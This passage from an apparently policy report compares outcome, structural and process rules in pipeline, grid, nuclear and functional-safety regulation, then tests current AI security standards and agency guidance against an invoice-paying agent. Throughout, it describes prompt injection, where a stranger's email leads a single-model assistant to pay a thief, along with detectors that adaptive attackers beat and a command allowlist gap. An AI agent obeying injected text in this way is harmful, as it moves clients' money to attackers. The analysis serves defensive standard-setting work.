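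The associations had reason to exaggerate, because their members would have to pay for the new measures. The Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that TSA received more than 380 requests for alternative measures, nearly four per operator, but no notification that a requirement had disrupted operations. The associations may have overstated the danger, or the alternatives may have averted it. Either way, a design rule that prompts so many requests for alternatives is poorly suited to its industry.

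### The wording before and after

In July 2022 TSA reissued the second directive in what it called a performance-based form. Dragos lists the new clauses beside those of the last prescriptive version, a light revision of the 2021 text. The table paraphrases some of these clauses.

| Subject | Prescriptive version | July 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Reset all passwords, including those on industrial controllers; plan to replace equipment that does not allow it | Set a schedule for resets; document other protections for components that will not follow it |
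| Login | Multi-factor authentication that complies with a named NIST guideline | Multi-factor authentication, or other controls that reduce the risk by a comparable amount |
| Malicious software | Run weekly antivirus scans | Block unauthorised code from running |
| Patches for control systems | Test within 35 days of release and install within 35 days of testing, or justify not doing so | Set a timetable based on risk; give priority to flaws on the government's list of those already exploited |
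| Separation of IT and OT | Separate the networks well enough for OT to keep running when a compromise takes IT offline | Separate the networks so that a compromise of either does not disrupt the other |

The rules for passwords, patches and antivirus scans, which had specified an action and a date in the old version, changed the most. The clause on separation changed much less because it already stated a result. It also addressed what had gone wrong at Colonial, where an attack on office computers stopped the flow of fuel. The international standard for industrial security, IEC 62443, similarly requires that a control system be able to separate its network logically from others, by whatever means the designer chooses.

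TSA published the outcomes and gave each operator 90 days to submit a plan describing its measures and schedule. The old requirements stayed in force until TSA approved the plan. According to Defense Daily, TSA head David Pekoske told senators that operators could continue what they were already doing or tailor their approach to their business. The old design rule thus became one acceptable way to comply.

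Once TSA approves a plan, its inspectors check the operator against that plan. TSA's *Information Collection Supporting Statement* says this gives both sides an agreed standard and removes "subjectivity from the process". It also means that "performance-based" is only partly accurate, because TSA enforces a design rule that each company writes for itself and does not measure how often a pipeline withstands an attack. This avoids imposing one design on everyone, but it requires officials who can tell a good plan from a bad one. The Congressional Research Service noted that some industry analysts doubted TSA had enough staff with the right expertise.

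The directives are emergency orders that last about a year, so TSA has to keep renewing them. According to TSA's *Renewal with revision to the Security Directive (SD) Pipeline-2021-02 series* (2024), every critical operator identified by July 2024 had an approved plan. TSA (2026) still describes the plans as a way to achieve "performance outcomes".

TSA proposed a permanent rule in November 2024 but had not finalised it by June 2026, five years after the attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the rule would cover about 293 operators, including 115 pipeline facilities and systems as well as railways and bus companies, and would cost an estimated $2.14 billion over ten years. It adds that President Trump's orders to reduce regulatory burdens could delay or narrow the rule.

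### Electricity

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the security of the power grid. The standards become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC approved the first set in 2008.

An early version required companies to use antivirus software and other anti-malware tools wherever technically feasible. Much of the equipment in a substation cannot run antivirus software, so companies had to document an exception for each such device. The version that took effect in 2016 instead requires them to deploy methods to "deter, detect, or prevent malicious code". A company can now comply by allowing only approved programs to run, or by removing the ways malicious code could reach a device.

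This was part of a wider move to what NERC calls results-based standards. NERC's drafters classify requirements as a performance to achieve, a risk to reduce or a capability to maintain. The last two are more like structural and process rules than outcome rules, so the term "results-based" covers much more than measured results.

FERC also found some of the looser wording too vague to enforce. Under NERC's draft, companies had to meet 17 requirements in a way that "identifies, assesses, and corrects" deficiencies. NERC wanted to stop treating every small lapse as a violation, but the draft did not specify how quickly a company had to correct a deficiency or how an auditor should judge whether it had. In 2013 FERC told NERC to clarify the phrase or remove it, and NERC removed it.

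Some design rules survived the move. Companies still have to assess new security patches at least every 35 days, and then install them or write a plan to reduce the risk. For password-only logins, the 2016 version requires passwords to mix character types and be changed at least every 15 months. NIST's 2025 guidelines prohibit both requirements. Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026) reports that NERC's new physical-security standard, which FERC approved in September 2026, adds a 1,500-foot proximity rule, which is easy to audit whether or not that distance is the right one.

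### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, in 2009. The central requirement, stated in one sentence, is that operators must provide "high assurance" that their digital systems are adequately protected against cyberattacks, up to and including the attack the NRC tells them to prepare for. The rest of the rule covers which systems need protection and requires a security plan that the NRC must approve.

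The rule does not quantify "high assurance", so an operator could not tell from the rule alone what would satisfy the NRC. In 2010 the NRC therefore published Regulatory Guide 5.71, which contains a template for the plan and a catalogue of more than 100 controls adapted from NIST's. Operators do not have to follow the guide, but the NRC accepts it as a way to comply. The industry's trade body wrote an alternative, NEI 08-09, which the NRC also accepted and most operating plants adopted.

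The guide includes a specific network design that arranges a plant's systems in levels, with the safety systems at the most protected one. Data may flow outwards from the two most protected levels but not back in. Plants can enforce this with a data diode, a device that can physically carry signals in only one direction. An office computer can then display a reactor's temperature, but no message can travel from the office to the reactor.

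For each important device, an operator can apply a control from the catalogue, use an alternative that protects as well, or show that the attack the control guards against is not possible there. This is flexible but takes a lot of paperwork. A plant with 1,000 such devices and 100 controls would have 100,000 decisions to document. The industry later wrote a method for grading devices by the consequences of an attack, so that less important ones need fewer controls.

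The NRC could revise the guide without changing the rule, and it did so in 2023. A legally optional catalogue can still become the norm, because only operators who depart from it have to persuade the regulator that their alternative complies. A deemed-to-satisfy design for agents would create the same incentive.

### A failure rate and a minimum structure

IEC 61508, an international standard first published between 1998 and 2000, covers electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. It combines outcome and structural rules more clearly than any of the security rules above.

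A company first works out how much it needs to reduce a risk, which determines one of four safety integrity levels. Each level has a numerical target. At level 2, a system that has to act no more than once a year must fail on fewer than 1 in 100 occasions when it is needed. (Level 2 covers the range down to 1 in 1,000, where level 3 begins.)

The standard also limits a system's level according to its hardware fault tolerance, the number of faults it can have and still work. A single device has a tolerance of zero, while two devices that can each close the valve alone have a tolerance of one. The required tolerance depends on how complex the device is and on its safe failure fraction, the share of its failures that either leave the plant safe or show up in the device's own diagnostics.

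Suppose an engineer proposes a single pressure controller containing a microprocessor. It fails, on average, twice per million hours. In 80 percent of those failures, it either closes the valve unnecessarily or reports the fault. The other 20 percent, or 0.4 failures per million hours, are dangerous and hidden. Technicians test the controller once a year (every 8,760 hours), so a hidden fault lasts half a year on average. The probability that the controller fails when needed is therefore about

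0.0000004 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.00175,

or 1 in 570. This is almost six times better than the level 2 limit.

The design still fails because, under the standard's usual route, a complex device with a safe failure fraction between 60 and 90 percent qualifies only for level 1 if it works alone. The engineer needs a second controller or better diagnostics.

The extra requirement makes sense because the failure rate may be wrong. The rate often comes from a database or a manufacturer's analysis, and a device in a hot, dirty plant may fail more often than one in a laboratory. If the true rate is ten times higher, the single controller fails 1 time in 57 and misses the target. Suppose instead that there are two controllers and that 10 percent of dangerous faults affect both at once. The pair fails about 1 time in 5,600 at the original rate and about 1 time in 480 at ten times that rate, which is still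 within level 2.

(If the engineer had treated the two controllers as fully independent, the calculated result at the original rate would have been 1 in 240,000, more than 40 times too optimistic. Shared faults matter for safety controllers as much as for layers of defence around a language model.)

Structural requirements can also have loopholes. If the manufacturer adds a part that closes the valve unnecessarily twice per million hours, the total failure rate rises to 4 per million hours, while the rate of dangerous failures stays at 0.4. The safe failure fraction rises to 90 percent, so the single controller qualifies for level 2, although it is no less likely to fail when needed and stops the plant more often. Reliability engineers have criticised the safe failure fraction for this reason.

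The 2010 edition added a second route, which allows a simpler structure if a company has good enough failure data from real use. Under this route, a single device that rarely has to act can claim level 2, though level 3 normally still requires redundancy.

IEC 61508 treats software differently. Software does not wear out, so its faults are mistakes people made, and every copy of a program contains the same ones. The standard lists development techniques, such as code analysis and formal methods, rather than requiring developers to calculate a failure rate for these mistakes. It grades how strongly it recommends each technique at each level, and it recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at level 2 and above.

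### Whether the rules improved security

There is very little published evidence on this question. No study seems to have compared attacks on pipelines before and after 2022, or on power companies under the older and newer NERC wording. Auditors have mostly checked whether companies complied and whether regulators kept track.

The inspector general of TSA's parent department audited the 2021 pipeline directives in 2023. HSToday reported that the audit found the directives should strengthen security, but that several critical operators had not met one or more requirements of the second directive. TSA had no formal system for tracking compliance and could not easily report which requirements remained unresolved. That directive was the prescriptive one, so compliance should have been easier to check, but detailed rules are of limited use to a regulator that does not record who has followed them.

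The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found a problem with the content of TSA's directives as well. In *TSA Is Taking Steps to Enhance Cybersecurity, but Additional Actions Are Needed*, Sherman (2024) told a House subcommittee that the directives did not align with leading practices against ransomware, the kind of attack that had prompted them. TSA also had no way to measure whether its efforts to protect internet-connected devices were working.

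The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had similar trouble with an outcome rule it adopted in 2009. In 2019 its inspector general found that its cybersecurity inspections were not yet fully performance-based, partly because suitable measures of performance were hard to identify.

Better record-keeping would not solve the whole problem, because serious attacks are rare. Suppose the country would average one Colonial-sized shutdown every ten years without a rule, and the rule halves that rate. The chance of no such shutdown in five years is then 78 percent with the rule and 61 percent without it, so five years without a shutdown would be weak evidence that the rule works.

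In functional safety, the UK's Health and Safety Executive examined 34 control-system incidents and traced 44 percent of them mainly to the specification, meaning that the system did what its designers asked but they had asked for the wrong thing. Another 20 percent came from changes made after the system was in use. The sample is small and does not show what IEC 61508 achieved, but it suggests that a calculated hardware failure rate leaves out many causes of real accidents.

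### How far the comparison extends to agents

The failure rates in IEC 61508 describe parts that break at random, but an attacker looks for the moment when a failure would do the most damage. In 2017 attackers installed malicious software on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were a type certified for level 3, and each had three processors so that it would keep working if one failed. This protects well against random faults, but an attacker can send the same program to all three processors. The plant shut down safely only because a check between the processors failed, apparently because of a mistake by the attackers.

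The controllers also had a physical key switch to prevent anyone from reprogramming them while the plant was running, but somebody had left it in the programming position.

Standards have more reason to require both a numerical target and a particular structure for agents than for valves. A valve's calculated failure rate may be wrong by a factor of ten, but studying the valve does not make it fail more often, whereas an agent's attack success rate can rise as attackers improve. The kind of structure used for industrial systems applies less well to agents. A second language model that checks the first provides weak redundancy because the same text may fool both, so a check in ordinary software is a better second safeguard.

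Industrial engineers also have an easier separation problem. A reactor does not need instructions from outside, so its operator can block all incoming data with a data diode and lose very little. The invoice assistant has to use information from outside mail, so a data diode would secure it but also prevent it from doing its job. The good reputation of network separation in industry is therefore only modest evidence for separated designs in agents.

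Industrial plants also change much more slowly than agents do. Control equipment often stays in service for decades, which gives regulators time to review a plan and operators time to carry it out. Since 2024, TSA has required pipeline operators to assess at least a third of their security measures each year and all of them within three years. A company might replace the model inside its agent several times in that period, so the structural parts of an approved plan would probably stay valid longer than any test result.

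Case-by-case approval would also be hard to extend to agents. TSA approves plans for about 100 pipeline operators, most of them large companies with security staff. If 10,000 companies used agents that could make payments, and each asked for alternatives as often as the pipeline operators did, the regulator would have 38,000 requests to judge.

Agents should be easier to regulate than pipelines in one respect, because testers can attack a copy of an agent thousands of times in an afternoon, which nobody can do to a working pipeline. Incidents involving agents may also be common enough for regulators to compare companies that follow a rule with those that do not, if companies have to report them. TSA started with a reporting requirement, and pipeline operators objected to it far less than to its password requirements.

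## What current AI security standards and guidance require

A company cannot tell from the text alone what would satisfy most current AI security standards, a weakness they share with the US nuclear regulator's "high assurance" rule. These standards either require resistance to attack without setting a pass mark, or require companies to assess and test their systems without specifying what results the tests must show.

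None of the main texts appears to require a quarantined reader or plan-then-execute. If a vendor built the invoice assistant as a single loop, in which the model that reads strangers' mail also makes the payments, the assistant could still comply with most of the texts, either as it stands or with a few added checks in ordinary software.

### The European baseline standard

The most formal text is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which the European standards body ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The standard is voluntary and covers AI systems in general. Anyone who claims to comply must follow its "shall" provisions, while its "should" provisions are recommendations.

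Provision 5.1.2-2 is an outcome rule that requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", as well as unexpected inputs and failures. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. This definition covers prompt injection, but the provision does not specify an attacker, a number of attempts or an acceptable failure rate.

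If read literally, the requirement would exclude any agent that depends on its model's own resistance to attacks, since even the most resistant model in Google DeepMind's tests eventually followed injected instructions in about a third of the scenarios. A loose reading would admit any vendor that had made some effort against attacks. Assessors have to choose a threshold between the two, and they may well choose different ones.

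Other provisions favour the looser reading. Under 5.1.3-1.3, operators choose their controls partly by cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Provision 5.1.3-4 adds that AI systems will remain riskier even after operators apply controls. The company that runs the invoice assistant could therefore identify prompt injection as a threat, decide that separating the assistant would cost too much, and accept the risk. If the assistant pays out clients' money, the clients may tolerate much less risk than the company does, but 5.1.3-1.3 does not mention their tolerance.

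Provision 5.1.2-6 is a structural rule that allows an AI system access to other systems and data only "as required for functionality" and requires someone to assess the risk. This would stop a vendor from giving the invoice assistant access to personnel files. It would not obviously stop the vendor from giving one model both the inbox and the payment tool, since the assistant needs both to do its job, and it does not limit who can trigger the permissions it allows.

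An assessor could make this provision much stronger by defining the assistant's function more precisely, which the wording allows but does not require. If the function is to pay registered suppliers, the assistant does not need permission to pay anybody else, so the vendor would have to restrict the payment tool to accounts in the register.

Provision 5.2.5-1 is a process rule. As part of a security assessment, developers must test every system they release, but they do not have to achieve any particular result. A developer could find that half of injection attempts succeed and still comply with the provision. Operators must also test before deployment, but the use of independent testers is only recommended.

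The rules on updates also mix recommendations with requirements. Developers "should" treat a major update as a new version and test it again, while developers and operators "shall" re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. A company that replaces the model in its coding agent would therefore have to repeat some evaluation. ETSI does not require that evaluation to include injection attacks, although a newer model can be easier to hijack than the one it replaces.

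The ETSI standard mentions prompt injection by name only in its introduction. Its provision on threat modelling gives other attacks as examples: data poisoning, which corrupts a model's training data, and model inversion and membership inference, which reveal information about that data. The standard requires technical controls that ensure "separation" for the environments in which developers build and tune models, but not for agents that read email from strangers.

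Provision 5.1.3-2 is less prominent but may help buyers more. It requires developers who cannot resolve a threat to tell operators, who must tell users. The vendor of the single-model assistant would have to disclose that a stranger's email might cause a payment. A buyer can act on that warning more easily than on a general assurance that the product withstands attacks.

A companion specification, TS 104 216, gives guidance on how to evaluate and validate a system against the provisions of EN 304 223, which itself contains no test procedures. However, ETSI lists TS 104 216 among the documents that are "not required for conformance". A contract that cites only EN 304 223 does not secure any particular method of assessment, so buyers should cite both. Even with a common procedure, an assessor still needs to know how much resistance to attack is enough.

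### OWASP's catalogue

OWASP's voluntary Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is more specific about agents. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including one on agents and one on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. OWASP intends every requirement to be verifiable and testable, and suggests that buyers cite individual requirements when they evaluate vendors.

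Each requirement has a level. Level 1 is for every AI system, Level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems, which would be the natural minimum for an assistant that pays invoices.

The requirement most relevant to the choice between designs concerns which component makes access decisions. In *付録 D* ("Appendix D"), a list of controls from a Japanese edition of an earlier AISVS draft, item 9.6.4 of the agent chapter requires the application to enforce policy in a way that "model output cannot bypass". The draft's MCP chapter has a matching item. According to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, the agent chapter in the final version includes runtime authorisation, human approval for high-impact actions, tool isolation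 and a way to shut the agent down.

A contract should cite such a requirement by version and number as well as naming a level, because some of the draft's numbers changed before publication. For example, the item on rotating agents' credentials was 9.4.4 in the draft and became 9.4.3 in version 1.0. OWASP recommends including the version in every citation for this reason.

If the invoice assistant's model writes "the employee has approved this payment", a rule like the draft's 9.6.4 requires the software to ignore that sentence and check its own record of approvals. This protects against false claims of approval, since an injected instruction can make a model write almost anything.

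But a stranger's message could still make the model call the payment tool with a thief's account number. The software would check whether this assistant, acting for this employee, may make payments, and because it may, the money would go out. The rule takes the decision about permission away from the model, but the model still chooses the action, so the rule is a weaker structural rule than one that prevents any outsider's text from selecting the account.

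Item 9.6.1 of the draft could also close the gap. It covered authorisation for each action down to its parameters, so the software could refuse any account outside the supplier register. It would do so only if the developer wrote a policy requiring it, as with CaMeL.

The draft also listed quick expiry for approvals of high-impact actions, as well as "approval parameter binding", which prevents an attacker from getting one action approved and then having a different one run. Jing found that his own system lacked this second protection.

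Some of the draft's items were design rules because they named components, such as a detector for prompt injection, a ranking that puts system instructions above those of developers and users, and the cleaning of third-party content. According to Beard, the final version still requires MCP tool responses to be screened for injected instructions before they reach the model. The draft's lists of controls for authorisation, input checking and isolation included neither a quarantined reader nor a plan fixed in advance. Adaptive attackers have repeatedly beaten detectors and trained-in rankings, so the components OWASP named had weaker evidence behind them than these separated designs.

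One probable reason is that a vendor can add a detector to a finished product in a few days, while separating the product may mean rebuilding it and giving up some of its functions. A catalogue for all AI systems also has to suit products that have no tools to separate.

The draft listed tests with adaptive attacks and warned against testing only known jailbreaks. Adaptive testing is better than replaying a fixed list of attacks, but the draft set no pass mark, so this is still a requirement on process rather than outcome. A single-model assistant could probably comply with requirements like these if its vendor added a detector, permission checks outside the model, exact approvals and a sandbox for its tools.

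OWASP (2026) announced in September that its generative AI project had received a separate Agent Control Standard as a donation, so OWASP may soon publish more on the subject.

### Advice from security agencies

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has stated the clearest official preference for a kind of design. Writing for the centre, David C argued that nobody can make a language model immune to confusion, so designers should focus more on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards" that limit what a system can do, and less on keeping malicious content away from the model. A deterministic safeguard is ordinary software that always makes the same decision for the same input. David C referred readers to the papers on CaMeL and the six design patterns but did not require any of those designs.

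His advice follows the structure of the earlier edition of ETSI's standard, published in April 2025 as TS 104 223. It in effect explains how to apply that edition to prompt injection, and it is much more demanding than the provisions. An assessor who wanted to give "withstand" a definite meaning could borrow from his advice. But the advice is a blog post, so a vendor could ignore it and still claim to comply with the standard.

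The single-model assistant would fail one part of David C's advice, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Attackers usually need several tries and their early failures may reveal them, so he also recommends logging failed tool calls, which suits any design.

The guidance on agents that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies goes into more detail. It contains about 100 recommendations, addressed variously to developers, vendors and operators. Several resemble structural rules:

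- Operators should have a central policy service check identity and authorisation for each request.
- Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.
- Developers should define explicit control flows so that an agent cannot plan its way beyond its authorised goals.
- Developers should give different functions to separate agents and control what passes between them.

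The recommendation closest to a quarantined reader is to divide duties among roles "such as 'Orchestrator', 'Reader' and 'Actuator'". This appears in a list about managing third-party components, and the agencies do not define the roles. A vendor could therefore comply using a reader that passes on long free-text summaries, which Cheng and Tsao found can still carry injected content.

The recommendation about control flows also does not require plan-then-execute, because a developer could let the agent revise its plan after every message and still claim that the control flow was explicit.

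The agencies recommend other measures that depend on models, including filters for injected instructions and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. The same text may fool both agents, so a developer who has to choose between this check and one in ordinary software should prefer the software.

The agencies' best-known advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It limits the use of agents rather than their design, their results or the vendor's process, so it fits none of the four kinds of rule. Under this advice, an assistant built like CaMeL may sort newsletters but not pay invoices, the same as a single-model assistant, so a vendor who invests in a safer design gains no additional permitted uses.

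This makes sense as a temporary measure while buyers cannot tell good designs from bad ones. The agencies cite immature evaluation methods and standards as a reason for caution, and recommend starting with low-risk tasks. They also recommend requiring both agreement among several agents and human approval for high-stakes actions. An organisation that followed the low-risk advice would have few such actions, so the agencies may have expected many organisations to ignore that advice.

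The German and French cybersecurity agencies, BSI and ANSSI, published *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* in August 2025. A zero-trust system checks every request, including those from its own network. The agencies apply this principle to the language model itself. Their guidance covers authentication and authorisation, restrictions on input and output, sandboxing, monitoring, threat intelligence and staff awareness. It also advises against running LLM-based systems with full autonomy and no human oversight.

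Most of these principles are structural, and none requires a separate reader. A vendor could apply them to the single-model assistant by restricting its accounts, checking its output and asking an employee to confirm payments. The assistant would then be much safer than an unrestricted one, but the employee would again be the main protection against a wrong account number.

In October 2025, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency opened a consultation on an agent addendum to its guidelines on securing AI systems. The agency says the addendum is not prescriptive. It asks organisations to map an agent's workflow, look for risks at each step and choose suitable controls, which makes it mainly a process rule. An organisation that did this carefully could decide to separate the reader from the payment tool, while one that did it carelessly could keep the single model, and both could reasonably say they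 had followed the addendum.

### NIST's overlays and ISO's guidance

US federal agencies choose their security controls from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. An overlay adapts some of those controls to a particular kind of system. NIST has a project to write overlays for AI, which it describes on the page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". At that point, overlays for single agents and for groups of agents were still proposals.

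A January plan from NIST (2026) lists five documents, the last of which, NISTIR 8605D, covers agents. The first four cover the general method, predictive AI, generative AI and AI developers. NIST planned to issue drafts throughout 2026 and 2027 and finish the series in 2027, resources permitting.

The project was already behind schedule. NIST had planned to publish the first draft overlay for comment in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, but its January plan moved this to the third quarter, which ended in June. When NIST updated the project page in October, the newest document on it was still the January outline. The agent volume comes last, so buyers may not have it in 2027.

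NIST's outline of an overlay for predictive AI, such as a system that scans applicants' résumés and predicts who will succeed, includes 11 sample controls. NIST added explanation to each control and adjusted a setting in one, but reworded none of the underlying requirements. An overlay for agents written the same way would mostly explain how existing controls apply to agents.

Some of those candidate controls would need considerable explanation. One restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, which, applied literally, would stop an email assistant from reading mail from strangers. Another, system partitioning, could support a separated design, depending on how NIST explained it. The list also includes formal correspondence, which requires a developer to prove that a system matches its specification, though few vendors could do that now.

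The catalogue also has an information-flow control, AC-4, which could support a rule about what untrusted content may influence. NIST assumes that users of the overlays already apply its standard controls for moderate-risk systems, which include AC-4. Most organisations use AC-4 to restrict where information may travel. To protect the invoice assistant, they would also have to use it to restrict what a properly received message may cause the assistant to do.

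NIST has no agent overlay yet, so the single-model assistant cannot fail to meet one. Following the overlays will be optional, since NIST lets organisations use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them.

ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard that circulated as a draft in 2025, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems and how to address them. It sets no requirements, so a vendor cannot fail it as it could fail a "shall" provision. Its main use would be to help organisations identify threats for the risk assessments that other texts require.

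### European law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Providers must, where appropriate, take measures against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not mention prompt injection, but its general wording seems to cover it.

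This is an outcome rule with no pass mark, like ETSI's provision 5.1.2-2, except that a regulator can fine a company for breaking it. It applies only to uses that the act classifies as high-risk. These would normally include an agent that screens job applicants, which an applicant could attack by hiding text in a CV, but not an assistant that pays a company's suppliers, however much money it handled.

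The act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025 sets later deadlines of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The Commission proposed the delay largely because the supporting standards were late.

If a company follows a harmonised standard, which is one that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the company meets the corresponding legal requirements. The company may also prove compliance in another way. An agent design described in a harmonised standard would therefore be a deemed-to-satisfy design.

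The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing a cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, numbered prEN 18282 in draft. EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under the act, although its title might suggest otherwise. ETSI refers to the act only to explain how its categories of developer and operator relate to the act's terms.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers more agents because it applies to most software and connected hardware sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. The act's security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. An assistant that a customer installs would fall under the act, but one offered only as a web service may not.

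Several of the act's requirements are relevant to injection. Based on a risk assessment, manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect them from unauthorised access, limit their attack surface and reduce the impact of incidents. These requirements include both outcome and structural rules, and the act lets manufacturers choose the technical means.

The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities could be the hardest requirement for a single-model assistant to meet. It is widely known in the industry that text from strangers can hijack language models, so a strict authority might conclude that no such assistant is fit for sale. The vendor would reply that this is a general weakness of the technology and that its risk assessment covers it. That reply is less convincing once a researcher has shown that a specific email makes the vendor's product send money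 to a stranger.

Even then, the vendor might train the model to refuse that email and call the vulnerability fixed. The duty to reduce the impact of incidents gives an authority a better argument for changing the design. If the payment tool accepts only registered accounts, a successful injection does much less damage, and the authority does not have to estimate how often injections will succeed.

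If a high-risk AI system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its essential security requirements, the law treats it as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The Commission has requested 41 standards to support the Cyber Resilience Act, with deadlines from August 2026 to October 2027. The last deadline falls less than two months before the Act's main requirements apply, so manufacturers may have to design their products before they know which standards they can use to show compliance.

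### How the clauses divide

The table sorts the main clauses and gives a verdict on the invoice assistant with a single model and no separation.

| Text | Clause | Kind of rule | Could the single-model assistant comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI, 5.1.2-2 | Withstand adversarial attacks | Outcome, no pass mark | Yes, unless the assessor sets a strict one |
| ETSI, 5.1.2-6 | Only the permissions its function requires | Structural | Yes, if the function includes both mail and payments |
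| ETSI, 5.2.5-1 | Security testing before release | Process | Yes |
| AISVS draft, 9.6.4 | Access policy that model output cannot bypass | Structural | Yes, with permission checks outside the model |
| AISVS draft, 2.1.1 | Detector for prompt injection | Design | Yes, with a detector |
| David C | Privileges drop to those of the text's author | Structural (advice) | No |
| Six agencies | Separate agents for different functions | Design (advice) | No |
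| Six agencies | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | Limit on use (advice) | No, and a separated one could not either |
| BSI and ANSSI | Zero-trust principles | Mostly structural (advice) | Yes, with restricted rights and human confirmation |
| Singapore's addendum | Map the workflow and choose controls | Process (advice) | Yes |
| NIST, NISTIR 8605D | Not yet drafted | Probably mixed | No text to comply with |
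| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on threats | Mostly process (advice) | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate cybersecurity | Outcome, no pass mark | Probably, where the act applies at all |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No known exploitable vulnerabilities; reduced impact | Outcome and structural | Doubtful after a published attack |

Nearly all the clauses that would exclude the single-model assistant are advisory, and the binding clauses are vague enough that the assistant could probably satisfy them. Legislators have good reason to keep the AI Act general, because it also has to cover medical devices and recruitment software, and a clause about payment tools would be out of place. They expect technical standards to supply the detail, but ETSI's standard is almost as general as the law, and the harmonised standards are late.

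No clause in the table sets a numerical test like the one in the sample outcome clause for the invoice assistant, and none limits what an outsider's text can do as strictly as the sample structural clause does. David C's principle comes closest, and he offered it as a simple rule of thumb for designers.

Regulators may still interpret the vague clauses strictly after an incident, as happened with the GDPR's wording in the British Airways case. A regulator investigating a theft through an AI agent could use the agencies' published advice to decide what security had been appropriate. The vendor would then learn what the law required of its design only after the theft.

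## What advisers recommend and how mixed rules would work

On 8 January 2026, CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, published a request for information asking the people who build, sell and study agents what future guidance should contain. The deadline was 9 March (Federal Register, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive counted more than 930 submissions, and *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) describes over 80 of them as substantive. The filers include Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, banks, defence contractors, security companies, university researchers and campaign groups. NIST said their answers would inform voluntary guidelines.

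*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that existing security practices still apply but need adapting. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing catalogues instead of creating a new regime. These findings don't settle whether the extensions should specify designs.

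The filings are evidence of what informed people want, but many of those people have money at stake. The filings also predate the strongest attacks of 2026. The number of filings overstates the number of independent opinions, because several AI developers filed both alone and through an industry body. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) and the filing from TechNet (2026), a trade group of technology executives, use the same phrase when they recommend combining deterministic controls with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses".

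### The case for minimum requirements

*Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), argues that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which the agent had permission to do something that nobody should have allowed. It therefore recommends that engineers first identify the outcomes they cannot accept and then make them impossible, a method that FDD takes from Idaho National Laboratory.

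For the invoice assistant, one such outcome is a payment to a thief. An engineer would list every way a thief's account number could reach the payment tool and then block each one, for instance by making the tool accept only accounts in the supplier register. FDD concedes that the method works only for outcomes somebody can define in advance, and adds monitoring and human oversight for the rest.

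FDD, a national-security think tank, wants NIST to set "minimum engineering requirements" for what agents may do, how they call tools, how developers change them and how operators contain them. Federal procurement rules would make these requirements compulsory, and testers would attack each agent before its first authorisation and after significant updates. The requirements would probably be mostly structural rules, since FDD does not ask for a particular pattern such as plan-then-execute. FDD is concerned here with Russian, Chinese and Iranian attacks on federal agencies. It would not bear the cost of compliance, and it does not estimate how much useful work the restrictions would prevent.

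The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asks for more independent assessment. In its filing, *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) argues that people with no commercial interest in an agent should identify its risks. He would allow one model to supervise another only as a supplement to ordinary software, which "cannot be deceived because it does not reason". That is an advantage, but such software can still be wrong. For example, a list of safe commands let Claude Code run `ping` without approval.

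Cheng and Tsao, of the security company Trend Micro, come closer to asking for a particular design. In a research paper, not a filing, they propose the two-part design they tested on OpenClaw as a baseline for all agents that handle untrusted content. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, asked for agents to run in virtual machines instead of containers, because containers share the core of the host's operating system. Virtual machines would limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but they would not stop the agent from using a payment tool it is allowed to use.

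### The case for leaving the design open

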